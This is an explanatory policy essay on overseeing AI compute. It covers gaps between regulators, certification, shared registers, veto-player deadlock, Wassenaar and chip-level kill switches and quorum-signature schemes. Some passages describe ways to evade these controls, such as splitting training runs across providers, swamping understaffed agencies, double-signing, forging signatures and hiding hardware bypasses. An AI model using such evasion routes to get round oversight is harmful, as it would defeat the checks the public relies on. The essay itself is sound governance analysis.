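Forum shopping requires a firm to look for a lenient overseer, but gaps can let harm through even when nobody is trying to evade oversight, because each overseer does only its own job. Cihon and colleagues give an example from environmental law. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace the worst chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are harmless to ozone but potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly three decades to amend the treaty to cover them.

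Compute overseers set different thresholds, and some measure different things. BIS measures how fast the chips are, while the EU counts the total operations used in training. The developer that rented just under 758 H100s would never reach BIS's limit, but it would eventually have to notify the European Commission if it wanted to sell its model in the EU. Each threshold may suit its own purpose, but an official who knows that a customer is below one can't conclude that it is below the other.

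Duties also vary by place. The November rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't seem to reach a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. The chips never leave the United States, so the export office has no export to license.

Rules that depend on what chips are used for leave further gaps. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show people, because it doesn't think they pose the same danger. But an operator could use the same chips to recommend videos in March and train a language model in April. An overseer that sees only the shipment would miss the change unless somebody monitored how the chips were used.

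The largest gap of this kind is military. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention leaves out national defence. If a defence ministry rented half of Harrow Point, a civilian safety agency might have no right to ask what was running there. Governments have good reasons to keep military work secret, but a broad exemption also lets them decide which work counts as military. A narrower exemption could require the ministry to report how many chips it was using without describing the work, so that civilian overseers would at least know how much of the site's computing they could not oversee.

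Confidentiality rules can keep overseers from combining what they know, even when they are willing to. American licence applications are secret, and Tran notes that the EU AI Act limits disclosure to what is "strictly necessary" without defining the phrase, and that firms can claim trade-secret protection with little evidence.

Suppose a developer trains one model in four stages, using a different cloud company in a different country for each. Every stage takes 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The total is 2 × 10²⁵, twice the EU's threshold, but each cloud company sees a customer that has used only half the threshold. The developer may have an innocent reason for splitting the work, such as a shortage of chips, but it is still the only one that sees the total. EU law requires the developer to add up the figures and notify the Commission, which works well only if the developer has nothing to hide.

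Each authority in this example could also reasonably think that another was watching. The host countries might leave the matter to the developer's home government, which might leave it to the countries where the training took place. Vague boundaries between overseers' duties are enough to tempt them to leave inspections to others, even when the overseers and their duties differ.

The Megaspeed inquiry shows how scattered the evidence can be. The company's headquarters were in Singapore, the alleged shipments involved subsidiaries in neighbouring countries, and American officials had the export records. Ang reports that Indonesian officials raided the local subsidiary during an inquiry the FBI had requested and found server racks without chips. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November that it was checking whether chips brought into the country had left again. These governments were able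 to cooperate, but did so after the chips had moved.

### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed jurisdictional certification as a remedy for forum shopping. An international organisation would set minimum standards for overseeing AI and certify countries that met them, leaving the certification of individual companies and models to national regulators. Participating countries would refuse to import goods that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them.

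This would make the laxest country less attractive. In the example of three countries, suppose the organisation certified the two whose safety tests cost $8 million and $20 million, but not the one whose tests cost $2 million. If losing access to markets and chips would cost the developer $15 million, training in the uncertified country would cost it $17 million in total, more than the $8 million it would pay in the cheaper certified country. The penalty only has to exceed the $6 million the developer would save on tests, so it need not be ruinous.

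Aviation already has something similar. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities, and in 2015 it raised serious concerns about Thailand's. The United States then lowered Thailand's safety rating, which prevented all Thai airlines, including safe ones, from starting new services to America. Thailand reformed its authority and regained the American rating in 2025. The regulator came under pressure because its failures hurt all the country's airlines.

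But Thailand needed access to the American market much more than the United States needed Thai airlines. Certification would be weakest against the countries that matter most for compute. The United States hosts most of the world's high-performance AI compute and controls much of the chip supply, so other countries would have trouble punishing it if it failed certification. China might choose to rely on its own chips and customers rather than accept an inspection. Certification would put more pressure on smaller countries that hope to attract data centres with lenient rules.

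A country can also pass an audit with good laws that nobody applies, so auditors would need to check what inspectors do and occasionally repeat their inspections. The proposal covers only civilian AI, as its title indicates, so it does not close the gap in oversight of military AI.

### A common floor and a common register

Countries that already trust one another could start with mutual recognition. Each would accept the others' approvals if they met a common minimum, but could still experiment with stricter requirements for developers under its own control. A developer would no longer face three different sets of tests costing $30 million. But developers would choose the cheapest acceptable approval, so the minimum would become the effective standard.

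Recognition must also be revocable, unlike European car approvals before 2018. Any participating overseer should be able to repeat a test and suspend recognition if the result is bad. That would invite some abuse by governments wanting to delay a foreign rival, but a short time limit and a requirement to publish the evidence would reduce it.

Neither remedy would reveal the four-part training run, because each approval would still cover only one part. Revealing the whole run requires a shared register. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each exported chip should be, even after several changes of owner, and having a certified third party run the servers that check its location. A register of compute could also record large rentals. If the four cloud companies reported the same customer, the register would show the combined 2 × 10²⁵ operations without any of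 the companies seeing another's business.

The hard part would be identifying the customer, because a developer could rent through four subsidiaries with different names. Cloud companies would have to find out who ultimately controlled each one. BIS already expects exporters and data centres to investigate Chinese ownership and control. A safety register would need the same information about every large customer, including American ones.

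An error in a register could also mislead every overseer that relies on it, so each should keep its own way to check the entries, such as electricity records or surprise inspections. Overseers should also agree on who can see which data. Other countries would hesitate to send Washington a list of their largest computing customers, and China would almost certainly refuse.

A group of countries could begin by keeping national registers in a common format and exchanging only the totals for customers above an agreed size. The EU AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable secrecy agreements, so part of the legal basis already exists. Governments that can't agree how strict to be with developers could still agree to count chips the same way, so a register is easier to start with than certification or mutual recognition.

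## When do many checks turn into deadlock?

A shared register or a common standard would need the consent of several governments, any of which could refuse. Requiring everyone's consent also makes existing rules hard to change, whether the change would weaken a good rule or fix a bad one.

### What an extra veto does

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) compares political systems by how easily they can change an existing rule. Tsebelis calls anyone who must agree to the change a veto player. Greece's parliament can change a law by itself, while changing an American law usually requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president.

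Suppose Harrow Point's three overseers must all agree to change a rule that requires 20 days of safety tests before a large training run. The safety agency would like 60 days, the audit body 40 and the foreign export office 30, and each would accept any number closer to its ideal than 20 is. That range is 20 to 100 days for the safety agency, 20 to 60 for the audit body and 20 to 40 for the export office. The three could therefore agree only on a number between 20 and 40.

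Tsebelis uses the term "winset of the status quo" for the set of changes that can pass. Adding a veto player can shrink this set but never enlarge it, because any change an existing body rejects still fails. Sometimes the extra veto has no effect. If the audit body lost its veto, the range would still be 20 to 40 days, because the audit body's ideal lies between those of the other two, and it likes any change they both like. Adding ten more overseers with ideals between 30 and 60 days would not change the range either.

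Now suppose the export office wants only 15 days, perhaps because its own industry has won it over. It would accept only a number between 10 and 20, while the others want more than 20, so no change can pass. Two bodies on opposite sides of the existing rule are enough to cause deadlock, while a dozen on the same side can still agree on a change. A government adding an overseer should therefore worry less about the total number than about whether the new one wants something very different from the rest.

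Deadlock can end when circumstances change, but that may happen only after an accident. If an accident convinced each overseer that runs needed 20 more days of tests than it had thought, the export office's ideal would rise to 35 days, and it would accept anything up to 50.

Changing how the bodies vote can also end deadlock. A council that decides by majority is a single veto player, because none of its members can block a decision alone. Tsebelis cites the Single European Act, which took effect in 1987 and replaced unanimity among the member governments with qualified majority voting on many subjects. Hundreds of laws followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years. The governments had agreed to the new voting rule because they wanted a single market, so the rule probably wasn't the only cause. A quorum of compute overseers would work much like qualified majority voting.

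### When every permission has a price

Several overseers can also hold up individual projects without disagreeing about any rule. In the 1990s the legal scholar Michael Heller noticed that many buildings in Moscow stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks outside. Anyone who wanted to use a building needed permission from several agencies, and each could refuse. Heller called this an anticommons, a resource that can go unused because too many people can keep others out.

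Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, turned the idea into a model. They imagine a car park where every driver needs a green permit from one seller and a red permit from another. To apply the model to compute, suppose developers need permission from *n* bodies for each training run, and each body sets its own charge. The number of runs, *Q*, depends on the total charge, *P*:

*P* = *a* − *bQ*

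Here *a* is the charge at which nobody would apply, and *b* is how far the charge must fall to attract one more run. A body that charges *p*, when the others' charges add up to *R*, collects *p*(*a* − *p* − *R*)/*b*. It collects the most by setting *p* at (*a* − *R*)/2. If all *n* bodies do this, *R* is (*n* − 1)*p*, which gives

*p* = *a*/(*n* + 1)

*Q* = *a*/(*b*(*n* + 1))

One body would allow *a*/2*b* runs and five would allow *a*/6*b*, a third as many. When one body raises its charge, some applicants drop out and every body loses their payments, but the body raising the charge considers only its own loss.

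In the table, *a* is $60 million and each extra $1 million in charges deters one run.

| Bodies that must all agree | Charge by each | Total charge per run | Runs a year | Total collected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $30 million | $30 million | 30 | $900 million |
| 2 | $20 million | $40 million | 20 | $800 million |
| 3 | $15 million | $45 million | 15 | $675 million |
| 5 | $10 million | $50 million | 10 | $500 million |

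Even the five bodies do badly, because they collect $500 million between them when they could have collected $900 million by agreeing on a joint charge of $30 million.

Buchanan and Yoon's model also covers the opposite arrangement, alternative authority, in which any one body can admit users even if the others object. Five such bodies would admit 50 runs a year and together would again collect $500 million. The model therefore gives 10 runs a year under cumulative authority, 30 under a single body and 50 under alternative authority. The exact symmetry depends on the straight-line relation between charges and runs, but the direction of each effect doesn't.

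Regulators seldom charge as much money as the market will bear, but they can impose delays, set conditions such as an extra round of tests, or demand concessions such as free computing time for a ministry. Concessions fit the model best because the regulator gains something from each approval and loses it if the developer gives up. Delay usually benefits nobody. An overseer that gains nothing from approvals has no reason to keep its demands low, so five slow agencies could be worse than the model predicts.

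Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that officials may not want to extract anything from applicants, and that the law may let them refuse only for good reason. They still think their model captures part of what happens. In 1999 Buchanan heard about an entrepreneur in Sardinia who wanted to build a resort with a hunting reserve but needed permits from a tourist board, a hotel and restaurant agency and a wildlife agency. Officials at any of the three could hold up the project without being greedy or corrupt.

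Having fewer training runs isn't necessarily bad. In the car park, a single owner chooses the best number of cars because extra ones cause congestion, but a dangerous model mostly harms people who pay none of these charges. The right number of runs could be 10, or none. But charges select the runs whose developers can afford to pay, and those may not be the safest. A rich company with a reckless plan could pay all five bodies, while a university with a harmless plan gave up at the second.

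The overseers could avoid this by negotiating one set of conditions with the developer. This would lower the total charge, but it would also give the developer a single negotiation to influence.

### Russia and the chip lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, keeps common export-control lists of arms and dual-use goods (those with both civil and military uses). Its 42 members update the lists by consensus, so any one of them, including Russia, can veto a change. According to the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024), the veto also covers the arrangement itself and its membership.

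Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Commission, citing testimony to the US Senate, wrote that Russia had reportedly blocked important controls on emerging technologies. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in mid-2026 that Wassenaar had failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. Members had discussed controls on semiconductors, quantum computers and 3D printing at Wassenaar, and many then adopted such controls at home.

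*Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS, lists many of the national controls from 2024. The table includes some of them, along with earlier and later steps.

| Date | Government | Chip-related step outside Wassenaar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | United States | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |
| May 2023 | Japan | Controls on chipmaking equipment |
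| February 2024 | France | National controls on advanced semiconductors |
| March 2024 | United Kingdom | Controls on semiconductor technologies |
| June 2024 | Canada | Advanced semiconductors added to its list |
| September 2024 | United States, Netherlands and Japan | Further controls on semiconductors or the equipment to make them |
| November 2025 | European Union | Common controls on chipmaking equipment and some advanced chips |

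The American rule of September 2024 rewarded countries for adopting equivalent controls by letting exporters send them certain controlled items without an individual licence. Nine European countries, Japan and Australia had already adopted or announced such controls.

The EU had more trouble because it has a single market. Valdis Dombrovskis, then its trade commissioner, explained that a company could move goods freely from a member state that controlled their export to one that didn't, and export them from there. By 2025 seven member states had their own lists, and Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that these could differ in wording, legal form and coverage. But the Commission had concluded in January 2024 that EU law gave it almost no power to impose uniform controls that the international groups had not adopted.

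In May 2024 EU ministers committed to working on a way to put controls that Russia was blocking into EU law, Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reported. They eventually did so without a new basic law, because EU rules already let the Commission update its list to match commitments that member states had accepted as members of groups such as Wassenaar. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", according to the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025). In effect, they had made these commitments to one another without Russia.

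The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September 2025, and it took effect on 15 November, more than three and a half years after the invasion. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, says this was the first time since the invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus. University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* names lithography and etching equipment, masks for printing circuits and some advanced computing chips among the additions.

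Wassenaar still functions. At its plenary meeting in December 2025, its members updated their controls on lasers, cameras and parachutes, among other things, and removed some temperature sensors from the list. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no new controls on chips. Tsebelis's theory predicts this pattern, since a veto player has no reason to block a change that does it no harm.

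Countries also had reasons other than Russia to act alone. Adding a technology to Wassenaar's lists could take up to three years anyway. The lists also apply to all destinations, whereas the American controls of October 2022 were aimed at China, and European governments are wary of joining controls that single China out. The United States might not have got its China controls through Wassenaar even if Russia had left.

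The other members can't easily remove Russia either, because the arrangement has no expulsion procedure and creating one would need Russia's vote. They could start a new group, but many countries' laws refer to the Wassenaar lists, and non-members such as Taiwan and Singapore follow them too. SIPRI notes that proposals for an alternative have gained little support. The United States has also become less involved, and reportedly restricted its officials' travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025. In mid-2026 Russia still had its veto, and the next plenary was due in December.

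### What happens if nobody decides

The effect of a deadlock depends on the default, meaning what happens when the overseers can't agree. The Wassenaar veto made it harder to restrict exports, so unlisted goods could still leave any country that hadn't restricted them on its own. If the members had instead needed consensus to approve each sale, the same veto would have stopped exports.

The UN talks on AI weapons have the same default as Wassenaar. In November 2026 a conference in Geneva failed to start negotiations on legal rules for these weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" with no clear content or settled legal status. Campaigners complained that armed forces were already using such weapons,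 and the agreement does not require them to stop.

The effect of disagreement among compute overseers depends on whether an activity needs their approval. A Chinese company that wants American chips needs an export licence, so a disagreement within the US government can hold up the sale. A developer that wants to train a model in Texas needs no federal licence, so the same disagreement lets the run go ahead. Under the AI Overwatch Act, a chip sale would need BIS approval, but would then go ahead unless Congress agreed to block it.

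Tsebelis points out that people who like the status quo like stability, while people who dislike it want change. A default of "no run without permission" suits people who think frontier training is too dangerous and governments that want to slow a foreign rival. It may also suit an established developer whose models are already trained when a newcomer's aren't. A default of "run unless restricted" suits developers planning larger runs, the companies that sell or rent them chips, people waiting for a useful model, and countries that lead in AI or hope to catch up. A developer can want one default for itself and the other for its competitors.

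The choice of default should depend on which mistake would be worse. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that delay costs $1.5 million a day for a 100-megawatt site, so a 90-day deadlock would cost about $135 million. Suppose a dangerous run would cause $100 billion of damage, and the delay would give the overseers time to find the danger and prevent it. Stopping the run by default would then be cheaper than letting it proceed if the chance of danger were above roughly 1 in 740. Nobody can estimate that chance with much confidence for a frontier run, but it is probably far lower than 1 in 740 for a small run on familiar methods. This favours letting runs proceed by default below a compute threshold and stopping them above it.

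A compute threshold can go out of date while the overseers disagree about changing it. If better algorithms let a developer get the same abilities from a tenth of the computation, a run that once needed permission would no longer need it, even though nobody had voted to relax the rule. If chips became much cheaper while a given amount of computation became less risky, a fixed threshold could catch hundreds of harmless projects. Those who benefit from either kind of drift only have to block an update to keep that benefit.

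### Ways out of deadlock

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the overseers renew it. In the Harrow Point deadlock, the rule requires 20 days of tests, while the export office wants 15 and the others want 40 and 60. If the rule is about to expire and leave no tests, the export office will accept anything up to 30 days, and so will the others. The overseers could then agree on 25 days, which the export office had been blocking. But they could also settle for 10, because even the safety agency prefers 10 days to none.

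The outcome depends on what replaces the expired rule. Suppose a 100-day testing requirement takes over. The safety agency would then reject anything below 20 days, and the overseers could agree only on a number between 20 and 100. A developer that wants shorter tests would have a reason to help them agree. If nothing replaces the rule, a developer only has to capture one veto player before each renewal.

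Cihon and colleagues list sunset clauses and periodic renegotiation among the methods that have often helped institutions adapt. For compute, it would be sensible to let the threshold expire but not the overseers' power to inspect. Leniency can also expire. For example, BIS's suspended affiliates rule will come back into force in January unless the agency extends the suspension again. Firmware that stops working without the overseers' renewal would build this kind of default into the chips.

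A deadline can prevent deadlock when overseers never decide. The EU's chip list took effect after neither the European Parliament nor the governments in the Council objected within the two-month deadline. The list could take effect without a majority in favour, unless opponents assembled a majority against it. Deadlines also limit how long each overseer can delay a permit. Five bodies that take 60 days each hold up a project for 300 days if they review it one after another, but for 60 days if they work at the same time.

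Treating silence as approval would be dangerous for frontier training. A developer could send an understaffed agency more documents than it could review before the deadline, and a friendly politician could help by cutting the agency's budget. But treating silence as refusal would let an overseer block a rival without giving reasons. A better rule might send an overdue decision to another overseer, named in advance, with its own short deadline. If that overseer also missed its deadline, small runs could go ahead, but the largest would have to wait.

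Countries that agree can also act first, as they did on chips. Cihon and colleagues cite some scholars who think a small American-led climate partnership helped because it bypassed deadlock in the UN talks and won non-binding commitments from countries outside the Kyoto Protocol. Domestic politicians bypass vetoes too. When President Mitterrand refused to sign a right-wing French government's decrees, the government passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

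A small group works best when its members control something outsiders need, as the Dutch and Japanese governments do with chipmaking equipment. A small group that agreed to limit large training runs would have less influence, since developers could train elsewhere unless the group also controlled their chips or their customers. Its members might also be the countries that least need restraining. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* attributes the growth of national and EU controls to Russia's veto, but those controls did not bring Russia or China into an agreement.

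A small group also needs a rule for admitting others. Under the American licence exception, a country can qualify by adopting equivalent controls, but the US government decides what counts as equivalent. The founding members of a compute agreement could instead publish the admission test and let an independent panel apply it. If they required unanimous consent for each newcomer, every country they admitted would gain a veto over later applicants.

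## Could shared keys on the chips give several bodies joint control?

Engineers could build AI chips that run only while several bodies keep approving their use. The hardware would then enforce cumulative authority or a quorum, even if an operator moved the chips to another country.

### How a chip checks for permission

The chips would rely on digital signatures. Each body generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. It uses the private key to compute a signature for each message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but can't feasibly forge a signature for a new one. The chip holds only public keys, so a thief who took it apart wouldn't find a private key.

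To require a quorum, the manufacturer stores the public keys of *n* bodies in the chip and sets *k*, the number of signatures the chip needs to accept a message. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short program for this. The program ignores signatures from anyone other than the *n* bodies, counts each signer once, and accepts the message when it reaches *k* valid signatures.

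*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless fresh permission keeps arriving. A signed order to stop wouldn't be enough, because the chip's owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the order. In the proposed design, a circuit on the chip generates a random number, and the owner sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs the number and returns it as a licence, which tops up an allowance that falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops performing a small but essential function, such as routing data. Old licences can't be reused because each request contains a different number.

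Petrie would put thousands of these circuits on each chip, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. He estimates that 10,000 would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

### Three signatures a week

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposed giving such a switch to international bodies. He would rather start by making people legally liable for harm done by AI. If that proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare for a dangerous advance.

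Under his proposal, industrial AI hardware would stop unless it received weekly signatures from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies would have to keep all the devices running or none.

This all-or-nothing feature would prevent the signatories from switching off one country's chips while sparing another's. Governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety laws, but Buterin thinks this feature would make such exemptions difficult. He considers militaries the most likely source of a catastrophe from superintelligent AI. He doesn't say why one signatory should be non-military, but that concern would explain it, since a civilian body could refuse even if the military ones wanted to continue.

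Limiting the scheme to industrial hardware avoids putting kill switches in people's laptops. Buterin expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending it to consumer devices. He also argues that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until somebody used it.

Petrie's off-switch would let the authoriser license some chips and not others, because each licence is tied to one circuit's random number. Buterin's single signature for all chips would remove that choice, but without the random numbers, the chips would need another way to reject last week's signature, such as a clock their owner can't change.

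A common signature can't stop one reckless developer without stopping everyone else. At Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of $1.5 million a day for a 100-megawatt site, withholding the signature for a week would cost about $1 billion for every ten gigawatts of data centres. The three bodies would be unlikely to do that over a breach at Harrow Point. But any one of them could threaten to do it to win a concession, and the threat would be most believable from a body whose backers own few AI chips.

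Buterin calls both liability and the hardware pause "temporary stopgaps". He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier. The pause would give people time to strengthen defences against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and manipulation.

### A second processor beside every chip

Buterin's switch can only turn chips on or off. Three reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency, describe a technology called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, that would let several bodies set more detailed rules.

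*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that would check everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside and could also blow tiny fuses that ruin the chip.

The second processor could help a developer prove a claim, for example that it had stayed below a compute threshold, without revealing its model. It could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run at the threshold unless the model passed a safety test. The power to set those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

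The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), has an appendix on how states might share that power. The scheme starts with a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, whose public keys the manufacturer puts into every device. Each main feature of the scheme prevents one abuse but makes another possible.

| Feature | Abuse it prevents | Abuse it opens |
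| --- | --- | --- |
| All approvers must sign new rules | Some states write rules aimed at another | One approver blocks a rule that everyone needs |
| Each update expires, for example after three months | Owners keep using old, looser rules | One approver refuses to sign the next update until it gets what it wants |
| A smaller share of approvers can extend the current rules | One approver holds everyone's chips hostage | An approver signs stricter rules but secretly extends the old ones for itself |
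| A baseline ruleset takes over if the rules expire | Approvers shut down small-scale computing | Owners exploit flaws that nobody can force them to fix |

If every approver must sign a rule change, the approver most tolerant of risk decides how strict the rules can become. Adding approvers makes it more likely that one of them will be very tolerant. A state that had secretly found a way around the rules could also veto any change to them, and so remain the only state they didn't bind.

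**Updates expire.** Suppose the rules on Harrow Point's chips expire on 31 March, and one approver says it will sign the next update only if a rival shares its best AI model. If nobody gives way, all 50,000 of the site's chips stop on 1 April, along with every other chip in the system. The threat is especially dangerous if the approver has learned to run its own chips without permission, because it would then lose nothing from the shutdown.

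Petrie and Aarne also point out that an operator can ignore a new rule for up to three months, until its current licence runs out. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but give approvers more chances to withhold renewal until their demands are met.

If fewer approvers are needed to extend the current rules than to change them, the chips can keep running during a dispute. But suppose any one of five approvers can extend the old rules, and all five sign a lower compute threshold. One of them could also secretly sign an extension of the old rules and load it onto chips in a data centre the others don't know about. Those chips would accept the extension because its signature is valid and they have no way to detect that a newer rule exists.

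If extending the rules takes *e* of *n* approvers, then *e* approvers can conspire to double-sign, and *n* − *e* + 1 can hold the chips hostage by refusing to extend. Raising *e* therefore makes double-signing harder and hostage-taking easier. With five approvers, requiring one signature means one approver can double-sign, but it takes all five to hold the chips hostage. Requiring five signatures reverses those numbers, and requiring three means either abuse takes three approvers.

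Aarne and Petrie suggest making chips report which rules they are running, but an owner could claim that any chips running other rules had been lost in transit. A more promising idea is to keep each approver's private key inside a guarded processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting updates. An approver could then extend the old rules or accept the new ones, but not both. If this worked, it would be safe to let a single approver extend the rules. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

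**A baseline takes over.** Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline ruleset to a bill of rights. It would always permit computing on clusters too small to be very dangerous, provided their outside connections were too slow for owners to combine them into a large cluster. It could also permit specific tasks that authorities had irrevocably approved, such as running a certain model with its safeguards in place. A hostage-taker could then interrupt frontier research but not most everyday uses of AI.

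A high limit on small clusters could allow dangerous training, while a very low one would protect almost nobody. Mistakes would also be hard to undo, because owners could refuse a correction and a model might prove dangerous only after its approval could no longer be revoked. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be too difficult for early versions of the technology.

They also consider a ratchet, which would let rules become looser but never stricter. This would protect owners from oppressive new rules, but nobody could tighten the rules in response to a newly discovered danger. A ratchet might suit the period after a serious accident, when governments could ban most large computing tasks and then permit them one type at a time.

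### Why major states would want a veto

The approvers could instead decide by quorum, with *k* of *n* votes enough to change the rules. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to resist this unless each holds enough votes to block a change alone. No known mechanism can guarantee neutral rules. A majority could slow a type of chip that only one country uses, or throttle a leading country's models until it shared its technology.

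If a change needs *k* of *n* votes, a state needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block it alone. (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) If a change needs 67 of 100 votes, a state needs 34 to block it. Two states could each have that many, but three couldn't. For five states to have a veto each, the quorum would have to be at least 81, and at 81 those five would hold all the votes. A quorum that satisfied every major power would therefore require near-unanimity among them.

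Some states might still accept the risk of being outvoted. A government that feared one country's dominance might want the others to be able to restrain that country, particularly if it didn't know which country would become dominant. A baseline ruleset would also make losing a vote less harmful, though Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept an indefinite ban on its frontier research.

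Smaller states would have little reason to join a system run by a few large ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting the smaller states act as one approver with a shared veto. The group would then need its own voting rule, and a large state might find it easier to win over a majority of the group than to win over another major power.

### Five bodies and three rules

Suppose five bodies hold keys, and a captor has a 0.1 chance of winning over each of them independently. If a decision needs three signatures, the captor must win over at least three bodies to approve an abuse. The chance of that is

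10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

The three terms are the chances of capturing exactly three, four and five bodies. If a proper decision needs *k* signatures, blocking it takes at least 6 − *k* captured bodies, which leaves too few honest bodies to approve it.

| Signatures needed | Captured bodies can approve an abuse | Captured bodies can block a proper decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
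| 1 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

Three of five looks like an excellent compromise, with less than a 1% chance of either failure. But that depends on independence. If there is also a 5% chance of something capturing all five bodies at once, the chance of approving an abuse with three signatures rises to

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.009 ≈ 0.058

The chance of an approved abuse is then 5.8%, nearly seven times as high as before, and the chance of blocking a proper decision rises to the same level. When a shared cause produces most of the risk, requiring more signatures does little to prevent abuse and mainly makes it easier to block decisions. Requiring all five would lower the chance of an approved abuse from 5.8% to 5.0% but raise the chance of a blocked decision from 5.8% to 44%.

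Shared capture of just three bodies removes the protection of the middle option, the three-of-five rule. Suppose three of the five belong to one alliance and are always captured together, with a probability of 0.1. Those three can then approve anything, so the chance of an approved abuse is back to 0.1, the same as with a single body.

Stealing a body's private key has the same effect as capturing the body, because the key works for whoever holds it. Petrie therefore recommends a quorum, so that a thief would need several keys. A quorum also helps if keys are destroyed. Under a three-of-five rule, the chips could keep running after two keys were lost, but under a five-of-five rule, the loss of one key would eventually stop all the chips. Petrie would keep encrypted backups in several places, although each backup could also be stolen.

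A weakness in the mathematics behind the signatures could let someone bypass every signatory at once. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the signatures proposed for chips are affected. The newer American post-quantum standards are not.

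The announcement still shows why building one method permanently into millions of chips would be risky. If an attacker could forge one body's signature, the same technique would probably work for all five. Petrie's main design fixes both the public keys and the circuit that checks them at manufacture, so nobody could replace them later. He recommends putting several kinds of circuit on each chip, including quantum-resistant ones and some that use a long shared secret instead of cryptography. Petrie and Aarne also prefer quantum-resistant signatures for rule updates.

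### What keys can't settle

A chip can check that a listed body signed a rule, but not whether that body should be on the list. *Resourced Authority* (2026) calls the key that signs licences "the locus of governance authority", and somebody has to decide who holds it. Petrie leaves that question out of scope. If the governments with the most chips choose all five signatories, the bodies may be formally independent but still be captured together.

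Petrie and Aarne would also let the signatories approve an update that changes who can approve later ones, which is useful if a body closes or loses its key. Under a three-of-five rule, though, three captured bodies could remove the other two and make a temporary capture permanent. Their design allows different quorums for different kinds of update, and changing the signatories should need more signatures than changing an ordinary rule.

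Keys also can't protect the people who hold them from pressure. If a president can dismiss the head of an agency that holds a key, the president may be able to get a signature by threatening dismissal, and the chip would accept that signature like any other.

Other countries would also have to trust whoever made the chip. A manufacturer could hide a way around the second processor, and requiring more signatures would not stop someone who knew about it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor, with the device locking if their outputs differed. They would also have inspectors test about one finished device in 1,000. If someone slipped in 1,000 doctored devices, these tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

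Existing chips are a more immediate problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that they would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development after manufacturers start serious work. If that work started in January 2027, the newer chips would displace the older ones between 2030 and 2034. Adding the device to existing chips would be faster, but owners might find an added device easier to remove.

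A state that can make its own chips could leave the system by making them without the device. No country has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips today, and building one would take long enough for others to notice and respond. Aarne and Petrie suggest deliberately spreading production so that no state or bloc could leave this way. That would give several countries a check on manufacturing, but a country that already fears being cut off might see the plan as a reason to build its own factories.

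Aarne and Petrie also model whether two rival states would keep an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each state, winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If an uncontrolled race has a chance *d* of ending in catastrophe, and the first state to cheat would otherwise win with probability *q*, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*W*(1 − *d*)*q* < 1

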